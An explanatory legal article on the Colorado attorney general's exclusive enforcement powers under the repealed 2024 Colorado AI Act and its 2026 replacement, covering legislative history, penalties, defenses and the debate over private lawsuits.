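# The Colorado Attorney General's Exclusive Enforcement Powers under the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)

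## What the Colorado AI Act was and how the attorney general became its only enforcer

The Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) was a 2024 state law meant to protect people from discrimination when businesses use AI systems in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. It made the Colorado attorney general its only enforcer. The attorney general never used that power, because the legislature repealed the law on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before companies would have had to comply. A replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also makes the attorney general its only enforcer.

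Both laws are in the same part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, the state's general law against deceptive business conduct. They are easiest to tell apart by year, as the 2024 Act and the 2026 Act.

Colorado voters elect the attorney general every four years. The attorney general runs the state's Department of Law, whose lawyers represent state agencies in court and sue businesses over fraud and other harms to consumers. Phil Weiser, a Democrat who took office in January 2019, was attorney general while the legislature wrote, postponed and repealed the 2024 Act. His second and last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will handle almost all enforcement of the 2026 Act.

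### What the 2024 Act required of companies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as signed by the governor, put most of its duties on developers and deployers. Developers were businesses that built or substantially modified an AI system, and deployers were businesses that used a high-risk one. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions significantly affected whether someone got education, work, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms.

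Suppose a Denver property manager with 80 employees licensed a tenant-screening tool that used each applicant's credit file, eviction record and income to produce a score from 0 to 100, and its leasing staff rejected anyone who scored below 60. Under the Act, the software company was the developer and the property manager was the deployer. The Act covered housing decisions, and the score was a substantial factor because the staff used it as a basis for accepting or rejecting applicants, even though a person made the final decision.

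The scores might be lower for applicants born abroad, because many of them have short American credit histories. If that gap were unlawful, it would be algorithmic discrimination under the 2024 Act, which defined the term as unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. The protected characteristics included race, national origin, disability, age, sex, religion and limited English proficiency. The definition contained no test for when a gap became unlawful, so that question depended on existing discrimination law.

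The software company had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination risks that it knew of or could reasonably foresee. It also owed the property manager a good deal of paper:

- the tool's intended uses, and uses known to be harmful;
- a summary of the kinds of data behind it;
- its known limitations, and how the company had tested it for discrimination;
- instructions for using and monitoring it;
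- whatever else the property manager needed to write an impact assessment.

The company had to describe on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days.

The property manager owed the same reasonable care and had to adopt a risk management policy, a written account of how it identified and reduced discrimination risks. It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, covering the tool's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. It also had to tell applicants about the tool before making a decision. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give the main reasons, including how much the tool had contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and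 to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If the property manager found that the tool had caused discrimination, it too had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, such as a smaller landlord, could have skipped the risk management policy, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on any suitable impact assessment the developer had given them. They would still have had to use reasonable care and give applicants the notices and the appeal.

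A company that met its specific duties got a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would assume the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The act also required any business offering consumers an AI system to interact with, such as a customer-service chatbot, to make sure they knew it was AI, unless that was obvious. This duty applied whether or not the system was high-risk.

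Although only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, some industries mostly answered to other regulators on algorithmic bias. An insurer counted as fully compliant with the Act if it was subject to Colorado's separate statute on algorithmic bias in insurance and the insurance commissioner's rules under it. Banks and credit unions could qualify in a similar way if they were examined under standards for high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the Act's.

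### Who usually enforces the Colorado Consumer Protection Act

The Colorado Consumer Protection Act normally has three sets of enforcers. Section 6-1-103 makes the attorney general and the district attorneys, the elected prosecutors in each judicial district, jointly responsible for enforcing it. Section 6-1-113 adds a private right of action, which lets people sue if a deceptive trade practice injures them. Section 6-1-105 contains a long list of these practices. For instance, a roofer who lies about the quality of the shingles may face a suit from the attorney general, the local district attorney or the homeowner.

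The 2024 Act added violations of its own provisions to that list. That addition alone would have let the attorney general, district attorneys and a rejected applicant sue over a biased tenant-screening tool. But the General Assembly wrote two exclusions into the enforcement section. It gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" notwithstanding section 6-1-103, which excluded the district attorneys, and denied any private right of action, which excluded the applicant. Lawmakers decided on the two exclusions at different times.

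### How the district attorneys dropped out

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) barred private lawsuits, and every later version kept that bar. It gave "exclusive" enforcement authority to "the attorney general and district attorneys" together. That spring, legislators changed which public officials could sue and whether they had to warn a company first.

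| | Introduced bill, April 10 | Senate Judiciary amendment L.001 | Senate floor amendment L.003 | Enacted law, May 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcers | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private lawsuits | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Temporary 60-day cure period | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | October 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | None | None |
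| Attorney general's demands for a deployer's documents | Only if relevant to an investigation | Only if relevant to an investigation | No such limit | No such limit |
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

A cure period is a fixed time in which a company may correct a violation before anyone can sue it. For the first year, the introduced bill required the attorney general or district attorney to send a notice and wait 60 days, but only if they decided that a chance to cure was "warranted". After that year, the enforcer could still offer the chance, considering factors such as the number of violations, the size of the business and whether a human or technical error was the likely cause. Companies therefore never had a guaranteed grace period to lose, and nothing in the enacted law stopped an attorney general from sending a warning letter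 before suing.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), known as L.001, rewrote the whole bill for the Senate Judiciary Committee but kept both features. The committee advanced the amended bill on April 24.

Rodriguez's floor amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), removed both features and again replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate passed the bill on second reading on May 2 with both committee and floor amendments, according to Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *SB24 205* (2024). After its hearing on May 4, a House committee sent on a text that kept L.003's attorney-general-only clause word for word. That text, an unofficial version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), combined the Senate's amendments with the committee's own. The summary at the front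 still described enforcement by district attorneys and a 60-day cure period because it covered only the bill as introduced.

A remnant of the cure period survived in the bill's affirmative defense, which lets a company escape liability for a proven violation if the company proves that it met certain conditions. Under L.001, a company had to find its own violation, fix it within 60 days, notify the enforcer and follow a recognized risk management framework. L.003 removed the deadline, the notice requirement and the requirement to fix the violation, so a company would only have had to find the violation and follow a framework. That looks like a drafting error. By the time the House committee had finished with the bill, the defense again required a company to cure the violation, though with no deadline.

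The amendment gives no reason for removing the district attorneys as enforcers, and neither does the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024), the official record of the House committee hearing on May 4. The summary lists Jeff Riester of the Department of Law, the office that would become the sole enforcer, as neutral on the bill. The Colorado AFL-CIO and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce both opposed it. Technology, banking and insurance groups and the ACLU of Colorado wanted amendments. The committee approved the bill 7 to 4. Nothing in the summary connects any witness to the question of who should enforce it.

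The bill and its amendments suggest an explanation, though only by inference. Even in the introduced bill, district attorneys had fewer powers than the attorney general. They could sue, but companies had to report discrimination only to the attorney general, who alone could demand impact assessments or approve additional risk management frameworks. L.003 widened the gap. L.001 had a single sentence allowing the attorney general to make rules, while L.003 listed six subjects for those rules, including the contents of impact assessments and the requirements for the presumption of reasonable care. Once one office was to write the rules and read the documents, there was a case for letting it bring all the lawsuits too, rather than having 22 district attorneys each work out what reasonable care meant for a piece of software. Businesses would also have had reasons to prefer one enforcer to 23.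 The texts do not show whether either consideration influenced Rodriguez.

L.003 also reduced what the attorney general could enforce. The introduced bill would have required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and it would have required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. The floor amendment removed both sets of duties. The introduced bill had also included criminal justice in its list of consequential decisions, but the version that passed did not.

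LegiScan's roll-call record, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the House passed the bill 41 to 22 on May 8 and the Senate gave its final approval 28 to 7 the same day. The votes came four weeks after the bill was introduced and six days after the Senate settled on the attorney general as the only enforcer.

### From signature to repeal

The attorney general never brought a case under the 2024 Act because of the long delay before its duties began. The Act was law for almost two years, but companies did not have to comply with its main requirements during that time.

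- **May 17, 2024:** Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act.
- **August 2025:** In a special session, the legislature passed SB25B-004, which moved the start of the duties from February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026.
- **February 1, 2026:** The original start date passed without effect.
- **May 14, 2026:** SB 26-189, the 2026 Act, repealed the 2024 Act and put a new law in its place.
- **June 30, 2026:** The postponed start date passed, with the 2024 Act already gone.
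- **January 1, 2027:** The 2026 Act takes effect.

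## What the attorney general could demand, sue over and recover

The 2024 Act occupied sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1707 of Colorado's statutes. Under it, the attorney general would have learned about biased AI systems from reports companies had to make unprompted and documents they had to hand over on request. The attorney general would have relied on the general provisions of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act for subpoenas, injunctions and penalties.

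### Reports and documents

The Colorado General Assembly put the reporting duties and the attorney general's demands in four subsections, each with a 90-day limit.

| Section | Who had to provide information | What they had to provide | What started the 90 days | Could they leave out trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1702(5) | Developer | Known or foreseeable discrimination risks | Its own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, or a deployer credibly reported that it had | Yes |
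| 1703(7) | Deployer | Notice of the discrimination it had found | It discovered that the system had caused discrimination | Yes |
| 1702(7) | Developer | The documentation it owed to deployers | The attorney general's request | No |
| 1703(9) | Deployer or its contractor | Risk management policy, impact assessment and related records | The attorney general's request | No |

A developer had to report discrimination that its system had probably caused, but a deployer had to report only discrimination that it had actually discovered. An employer that strongly suspected discrimination but had not confirmed it could therefore have stayed silent. Both developers and deployers had to report "without unreasonable delay", and within 90 days at most.

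Sections 1702(7) and 1703(9) allowed the attorney general to demand documents without a complaint, suspicion or court order. The attorney general could, for example, have written to every company selling tenant-screening software in Colorado to see how they tested it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado's Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024), a call for public comments, included a question about how often companies should make their assessments available under section 1703(9), so the office may have been considering regular filings as well as occasional requests.

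These demands covered documents, not the AI system itself. A developer had to produce its training data summaries, its description of how it tested for discrimination and its instructions for use, but not its source code or raw test results. A deployer had to keep all its impact assessments and the records behind them for at least three years after it stopped using a system. The attorney general could have compared assessments from year to year to see whether a known problem had gone away.

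Companies could not use the Act's trade-secret exemptions to refuse a demand. The exemption in section 1702(6) applied only to subsections (2) to (5), and the one in section 1703(8) only to subsections (2) to (5) and (7). Section 1702(7) also let developers mark documents as containing trade secrets, which they would hardly need to do if they could remove the secrets first. This weakens a possible argument that a developer owed the attorney general only what it gave its customers, with the trade secrets removed.

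The documents that the attorney general could demand were exempt from the Colorado Open Records Act, so the public could not have used that law to get them. The AI Act did not exempt the discrimination reports that companies had to make without being asked.

A company that handed over a document containing its lawyers' advice did not waive attorney-client privilege or the protection for work prepared for litigation. It could probably have withheld the advice, since section 1705(3) excused companies from any duty that would violate an evidentiary privilege. Section 1705(9) would have required the company to show that the exemption applied.

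A landlord that qualified for the small-business exemption would have had nothing to produce in response to a demand under section 1703(9), because it did not need a risk management policy or impact assessment. The attorney general could still have asked the software company for its documentation, or investigated the landlord under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

### From a violation to a lawsuit

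Section 1706(1) made the attorney general the only enforcer, and section 1706(2) made a violation an "unfair trade practice" under section 6-1-105(1)(hhhh), which the Act added to the list of deceptive trade practices.

The mismatch between "unfair" and "deceptive" probably made no difference, although a defendant might have argued that remedies for deceptive practices did not apply to an unfair one. Section 1706(2) cited the list in section 6-1-105, and everything on that list is a deceptive trade practice. The main civil penalty does not depend on either word, because it applies to a violation of any provision in the article of the statutes that included the 2024 Act.

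A company could commit this deceptive trade practice without deceiving anyone. An employer that told every applicant about a biased hiring tool could still have violated the Act by using the tool carelessly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024* (2024) lists many other practices that count only if the business acted "knowingly or recklessly", but paragraph (hhhh) had no such condition. The company's knowledge would still have mattered, because its duty of care covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks. Under section 6-1-103, the attorney general also does not have to prove that a practice had a significant public impact.

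The attorney general needs "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has committed a deceptive trade practice before using the general investigative powers. *Powers of attorney general and district attorneys* (2026) and *Subpoenas* (2026), the current statutes as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, both include this requirement. With reasonable cause, the attorney general can request sworn written statements and examine records under section 6-1-107, and subpoena witnesses and documents and hold hearings under section 6-1-108. Using these powers, the attorney general could have sought individual applicants' scores, or emails between an employer and its software supplier.

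Both sections apply to companies outside Colorado. If a company's records are in another state, it must make them available in Colorado or pay for the attorney general's staff to examine them where they are.

The power to examine people under oath fits employers less well than shops, because section 6-1-107 allows it "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any property" and an employer that rejects a job applicant is not selling anything. The subpoena power has no such limit, so the attorney general would probably have used that against employers instead.

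If a company ignores a subpoena or refuses to cooperate with an investigation, section 6-1-109 lets the attorney general ask a court to order it to comply. That section does not mention the document demands in the 2024 Act. Refusing one would probably have violated the Act, so the attorney general could have sued over it.

### Injunctions, compensation and penalties

Section 6-1-110, in the current text on Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general ask a court for a temporary restraining order or an injunction. For example, a judge could have ordered an employer to stop using a biased tool. The court can also order whatever is necessary to "completely compensate" people the practice injured, or to take away the company's unjust gains.

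Instead of suing, the attorney general can settle by accepting an "assurance of discontinuance", a company's promise to stop. The company may agree to pay the costs of the investigation and return money to consumers. The assurance is a public record unless the attorney general decides to keep it confidential. Proof that the company broke its promise counts as initial evidence of a deceptive trade practice in a later case.

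Civil penalties are in section 6-1-112. The current text on Counsel Stack, which includes amendments from August 2025, sets these maximums:

- $20,000 for each violation, with a separate violation for "each consumer or transaction involved";
- $50,000 for each violation against an elderly person, which the Colorado Consumer Protection Act defines as someone aged 60 or over;
- $10,000 for each violation of a court order or injunction.

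The money goes to the state's general fund. A company that loses must also pay the attorney general's legal costs and fees under section 6-1-113(4). The attorney general generally has three years to sue from the date of the practice, the date of the last in a series of practices, or the date the consumer discovered or should have discovered the practice. Violating the 2024 Act was not a crime under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which limits criminal penalties to pyramid schemes and a few other offenses.

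A 2019 law raised the general maximum penalty from $2,000 to $20,000 and the maximum for elderly victims from $10,000 to $50,000, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. The older text, in Justia's *Civil penalties* (2016), also capped the general penalty at $500,000 for a related series of violations. The current general penalty has no such cap, so the total could exceed that amount when software makes the same mistake about thousands of people.

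### How a company could defend itself

Sections 1702(1) and 1703(1) gave a company its first protection, a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. To qualify, the company had to meet its specific duties and any further requirements in the attorney general's rules. The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption with, for example, evidence that managers had seen test results showing obvious bias and ignored them.

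The presumption of reasonable care gave companies limited protection. A plaintiff in a civil case ordinarily has to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway, so a company without the presumption would not automatically have lost. The presumption also didn't help a company accused of breaking a specific duty, such as the duty to tell applicants about a tool.

The wording was also circular. A developer or deployer was presumed to have used reasonable care if it "complied with this section", but the section included the duty to use reasonable care. Read literally, a company had to prove that it had used reasonable care before a court would presume it. The sensible reading is that the company had to comply with the section's other duties. Technology-industry proposals on the Colorado General Assembly's website would have replaced the presumption with a rule deeming a developer to have used reasonable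 care, which the attorney general could not have rebutted.

The affirmative defense in section 1706(3) was broader, because it applied to any violation of the Act. The company had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through one of the following:

- feedback that it encouraged deployers or users to give;
- adversarial testing or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail;
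- an internal review.

The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognized risk management framework. The main option was to follow both the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company could instead follow another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one the attorney general had designated. The statute joined the NIST framework and the ISO standard with "and", but the Colorado Department of Law left out the ISO standard when it described the defense. A company that relied on that description and followed only the NIST framework would have risked losing its defense.

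Section 1706(4) placed the burden of proof on the company, but oddly required it to demonstrate the defense "to the attorney general", even though it would have raised the defense in court. Legislators may have expected companies to make their case before the attorney general sued. It is hard to believe that they meant to give the final say to the attorney general, who would be the plaintiff.

Section 1707 allowed but did not require the attorney general to make rules, which could have settled some of these questions. The rules could cover what developers' documents, company notices, risk management policies and impact assessments had to contain, and the requirements for the presumption and the affirmative defense. In 2024, the Department of Law asked what further requirements companies should meet to qualify for the presumption and which other frameworks the department should designate.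 The legislature repealed the Act before the attorney general adopted any rules.

### An example with 50 job applicants

Suppose the 2024 Act had taken effect on June 30, 2026, and a grocery distributor in Aurora with 400 employees used an online test to screen warehouse applicants. The test scored people partly on how fast they clicked through the questions, which lowered the scores of applicants with impaired hands. The distributor rejected 50 of these applicants, all Colorado residents who could have done the job.

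On September 1, the attorney general asked for the distributor's impact assessment, although nobody had complained. The distributor had until November 30 to produce it. The assessment covered race and sex but did not mention disability, even though the test depended on clicking speed. That gave the attorney general reasonable cause to investigate further. The attorney general then subpoenaed the test scores and hiring records and found the 50 rejections.

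The distributor could also have lost its presumption of reasonable care because of the missing analysis. Section 1703 required an impact assessment to analyze any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. If a court decided that the risk to disabled applicants was foreseeable, the distributor would not have complied with that section and could not have claimed the presumption. The attorney general would still have had to prove that the distributor failed to use reasonable care.

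The affirmative defense would have depended on how the distributor found the problem. If its own review had uncovered the problem in August, it would have had a good case, provided it had removed the speed score, reconsidered the 50 applicants and followed a recognized framework. If it had started looking only after the attorney general's letter arrived, it could have pointed out that the Act did not require the review to come before an official request. The attorney general could have replied that the letter, not the company's review process, led to the discovery. The Act's wording supports either argument.

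If both protections failed, the maximum penalty for one violation per applicant would have been 50 × $20,000 = $1 million. A judge could have imposed far less, because the general penalty has no minimum. Under the $2,000 maximum that applied before 2019, the same calculation gives $100,000.

The $1 million figure also depends on a court counting each applicant separately. The 2024 Act defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, but only for its own provisions, and the penalty section is in another part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The distributor could have argued that job applicants are not consumers in the ordinary sense and that one faulty assessment was one violation, with a maximum penalty of $20,000. The attorney general could have answered that each job application was at least a "transaction".

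If ten of the applicants had been 60 or older, the maximum penalty would have risen to $1.3 million (40 × $20,000 plus 10 × $50,000). If the distributor had also failed to tell the applicants about the tool before rejecting them, the attorney general could have sought another penalty for each person. The applicants would have received none of this money. To compensate them, the attorney general would have had to seek a separate order under section 6-1-110.

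### What the applicants could do themselves

The 50 applicants could not have sued the distributor for violating the 2024 Act. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk management guidance, explained in a legal commentary that section 1706(6) barred the private suits that section 6-1-113(1) usually allows.

It is less clear how much else section 1706(6) closed off. It provided that the Act was neither "the basis for" nor "subject to" a private right of action over violations of the Act "or any other law", but section 1706(5) provided that nothing in the Act affected any right, claim or remedy "available at law or in equity".

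Read broadly, "any other law" would have blocked private discrimination suits over AI systems that the Act covered. The distributor could have argued that only the attorney general could take action over its screening tool, so the applicants could not sue even under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, the state's general law against discrimination in employment and housing. Under that reading, section 1706(5) would have preserved very little. Claims under federal law, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act, would still have been available because a state cannot abolish federal rights.

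A narrower reading gives both subsections some effect. Under it, applicants could not have based a claim on a violation of the 2024 Act, either under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act or by arguing that the violation automatically made the distributor negligent. But they could have sued over the same rejections under a law that already gave them a claim. The grammar supports this reading, since section 1706(6) limited what the Act itself could support and did not mention suits over AI systems in general. In such a suit, the distributor could not have relied on the presumption or the affirmative defense, because section 1706(5) confined both to cases brought by the attorney general.

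Even under the narrower reading, it is unclear whether the applicants could have used a violation as evidence. In a discrimination suit, they might have wanted to show a jury that the distributor's impact assessment ignored disability. The distributor would have objected that this made the Act part of the "basis" for their claim. The applicants would have answered that their claim rested on discrimination law and the assessment only helped to prove it. No court resolved this question before the repeal. The 2026 Act omits the phrase "or any other law" and, according to IRMI, creates no "new private right of action".

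## Should individuals also be able to sue?

Consumer, labor and civil rights groups wanted people like the 50 rejected applicants to be able to sue under the 2024 Act themselves. Business groups wanted to keep the ban on private lawsuits, and the legislature kept it in both Acts. A middle option was to let district attorneys sue alongside the attorney general.

### The case for one public enforcer

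If every rejected applicant could have sued over the Act's new duty of reasonable care, many judges might have interpreted the duty at the same time and reached different conclusions. A single office could bring a few test cases and give companies one interpretation to follow.

The state's leaders wanted individuals to bring their complaints to the attorney general. A month after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising to revise the Act. The Act's right of appeal let consumers ask the company to reconsider, but the three officials proposed to treat it as a right to ask the attorney general to investigate. Consumers could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission, which handles discrimination complaints.

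The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce drafted a similar plan in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). It would have required the attorney general to set up a procedure for receiving consumers' concerns and to use those concerns to decide whom to investigate. The business groups argued that this would help the office spot trends across companies and industries, which a person with only their own rejection letter can't do.

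They also wanted the attorney general to give every company 90 days to fix a violation before suing, to avoid "punishing good faith actors" who missed a technical requirement of a new law. Much of the opposition to private suits comes from the same worry. If an employer finishes its yearly impact assessment two weeks late and nobody is harmed, an attorney general can send a letter and take no further action, but a class-action lawyer who earns a share of the recovery has a reason to claim a separate violation for every applicant.

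The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national trade group, criticized much of a proposed replacement for the Act but welcomed its lack of a new private right of action. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), many businesses feared that plaintiffs would use the Act's ambiguities to sue despite the 2024 ban on private suits.

Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, argued that Colorado's civil rights laws already applied to algorithms and that legislators should fill any gaps sector by sector. On that view, people who suffer discrimination can already sue, and letting them sue under the AI Act too would mostly add lawsuits over paperwork.

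### The case for private lawsuits

In December 2024, 13 organizations, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, asked policymakers to strengthen the Act. Their letter, posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), called for giving both consumers and district attorneys "the right to seek redress in court". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also signed, stressed the private right of action in its announcement, *Advocacy Groups Call on Colorado Lawmakers to Strengthen the State's AI Act* (2024).

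Supporters' most direct argument for private lawsuits is that people could seek compensation themselves. Only the attorney general could have sought it under the 2024 Act, so an applicant with a strong case could have received nothing if the office was busy with opioid or housing cases.

The other argument for private lawsuits is that the law will go unenforced if its only enforcer runs short of money or staff, or loses interest. In Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law* (2025), several groups asked legislators for either a private right of action or more enforcement resources for the attorney general. The handout also listed exclusive enforcement among the ways the Act had already limited the burden on businesses, so the groups regarded it as a concession.

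Supporters of private suits also argue that these suits would not leave the law inconsistent, because Colorado's appeals courts resolve conflicts between trial judges, as they already do under the rest of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. An appeals court's published ruling guides everyone, whereas a settlement with the attorney general binds only the company that signs it.

### District attorneys and the 2025 proposals

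Letting district attorneys enforce the act too would have provided a backup when the attorney general did not pursue a case, without bringing in lawyers who depend on fees. But applicants would still have had to persuade a public official to act, and small district attorneys' offices would have struggled to analyze hiring software.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), as Rodriguez introduced it in the August special session, would have replaced the 2024 Act with a shorter disclosure law. It barred private suits based on that law but left out the clause making the attorney general the only enforcer. Because a violation would still have been a deceptive trade practice, the bill would probably have restored the district attorneys' role through their ordinary powers under section 6-1-103.

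The bill would also have helped people who sued under other laws. If an employer's use of an AI system led to illegal discrimination against an applicant, the developer and the employer would have been jointly and severally liable, so the applicant could have collected the full damages from either one. The developer could have avoided this liability by proving that the employer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that the developer had either forbidden the misuse or could not have foreseen it.

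EPIC (2025) testified for this bill even though it had no private right of action. EPIC evidently cared more about keeping the Act's disclosure and correction rights than about who could sue over them.

An early version of the rival bill, Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1008* (2025), gave the attorney general exclusive authority over its consumer protection rules. Individuals could have taken discrimination complaints against developers to the Colorado Civil Rights Division. An amendment prepared for a House committee, Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2025), would have protected consumers' existing right to sue over AI systems under section 6-1-113. It could have helped a customer a company had deceived about what its AI product did.

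None of this became law. On August 24, the House amended the rival bill, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* (2025), so that it only delayed the AI Act until October 1, 2026. The legislature then reduced SB25B-004 to a delay too.

### How much money and staff the attorney general had

Colorado's nonpartisan Legislative Council Staff estimates each bill's cost to the state in a fiscal note. Its *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) for the 2024 Act included no additional money for the Department of Law. The staff published its first estimate for the 2026 Act, *SB 26-189* (2026), on May 4. Two days later, a revised version, also titled *SB 26-189* (2026), cut that estimate by more than half.

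| | 2024 Act, final estimate | 2026 Act, first estimate | 2026 Act, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for the Department of Law | None | $100,403 | $46,190 |
| Extra staff | None | 0.8 of a full-time post | 0.4 of a full-time post |
| Work the money covers | None | Consultation and rulemaking | Consultation and rulemaking |
| Extra money the following year | None | None | None |

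The $46,190 pays for two-fifths of an assistant attorney general's time in the budget year that began in July 2026. That lawyer is to consult businesses and consumer advocates and help write the rules due by January 1, 2027. None of the estimate is for investigating companies or suing them.

The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many cases the office could bring. The department already has consumer protection lawyers, and the staff who wrote the fiscal notes for both Acts assumed that it would handle AI complaints with existing resources and rank them against its other deceptive trade practice complaints. They also assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach court. If that is wrong, the attorney general will have to take people off other work or ask for more money.

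Legislators gave the courts' probation service money to comply with the 2024 Act before they gave the attorney general any to enforce it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025), an August fiscal note, reports that they had funded half a post at the Judicial Department because its probation software assigns people risk scores. No other agency had received money for the Act.

Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, gave the critics some support. Commenting on an unsuccessful bill to amend the 2024 Act, he warned that its duties for deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge for our department". Deployers could include almost any organization that bought AI software, many of them unprepared for the work.

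Weiser wanted legislators to delay the Act and put the duty to write impact assessments on developers, of which there are far fewer. He did not propose private lawsuits. His testimony is good evidence that his office expected to be short of resources, but it supports a narrower law or a bigger budget as much as it supports letting individuals sue.

### The Colorado Privacy Act and New York City

Colorado has already tried public enforcement with the Colorado Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2023. The attorney general and the district attorneys enforce the act. It gives people rights over their personal data but no express right to sue over violations, an omission that the ACLU of Colorado (2025) called a critical shortcoming.

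The attorney general appears to have announced no lawsuit or settlement under that law by the end of 2025. But the office joined California and Connecticut in a September 2025 sweep, writing to companies that seemed to ignore the browser signals people use to opt out of the sale of their personal data.

The attorney general's office may have settled problems by letter, because until January 2025 the law gave companies 60 days to fix correctable violations. The absence of public cases therefore does not prove neglect, but people outside the office cannot tell from it whether compliance was good or enforcement was weak. The district attorneys do not seem to have brought public cases either, which suggests that letting them enforce the AI Act might have changed little.

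New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023 and relied mainly on complaints.

The New York State Comptroller audited that work in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years. Operators on the city's 311 line failed to correctly route three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

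The audit is strong evidence that regulators shouldn't wait for complaints about software most applicants never see. It gives less support to private lawsuits, because people who don't know that a tool rejected them are as unlikely to sue as to call 311. Colorado's 2024 Act would have avoided part of the problem by letting the attorney general demand impact assessments without a complaint, though it is unclear whether the office would have had enough staff to read them.

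### What private lawsuits cost in Illinois

Businesses that fear private suits often point to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

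In 2023 the same court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, which greatly increased the amount a company could owe. The restaurant chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use company computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. Under that limit, 9,500 workers could recover a total of between $9.5 million and $47.5 million.

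Illinois also shows that private suits can compensate many people. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over its face-tagging feature, and about 1.6 million people received money. A public enforcer could have sought penalties from Facebook, but it seems unlikely that one could have gotten money to that many users under a law like Colorado's 2024 Act.

If Colorado had only removed its ban on private lawsuits, damages would have followed section 6-1-113 of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act rather than these figures. That section normally gives a successful plaintiff actual damages or $500, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and triple damages for bad faith. The $500 minimum does not apply in class actions. Plaintiffs must also show that the practice injured them and significantly affected the public, so a lawsuit over an assessment filed two weeks late would have been weak.

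The attorney general could have threatened a company with greater liability than most private plaintiffs could. If the 50 applicants at the Aurora distributor had each sued and won the $500 minimum, they would have received $25,000 in total before legal fees, whereas the attorney general's maximum penalty was $1 million. Applicants who lost months of wages could have claimed much more, but they would have had to prove those losses.

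The Illinois comparison is therefore a good argument against fixed damages for every violation, but a weaker one against private suits in general. Legal fees are the strongest part of that broader argument. Even a modest claim can be expensive to fight, and a company may settle a weak one because winning would cost more.

### What a rejected applicant can still claim

Applicants can still sue over discrimination itself. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and federal laws on race, sex, age and disability apply whether a manager or a computer rejects someone, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly preserves such claims. Before suing, job applicants usually have to file a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, generally within 300 days.

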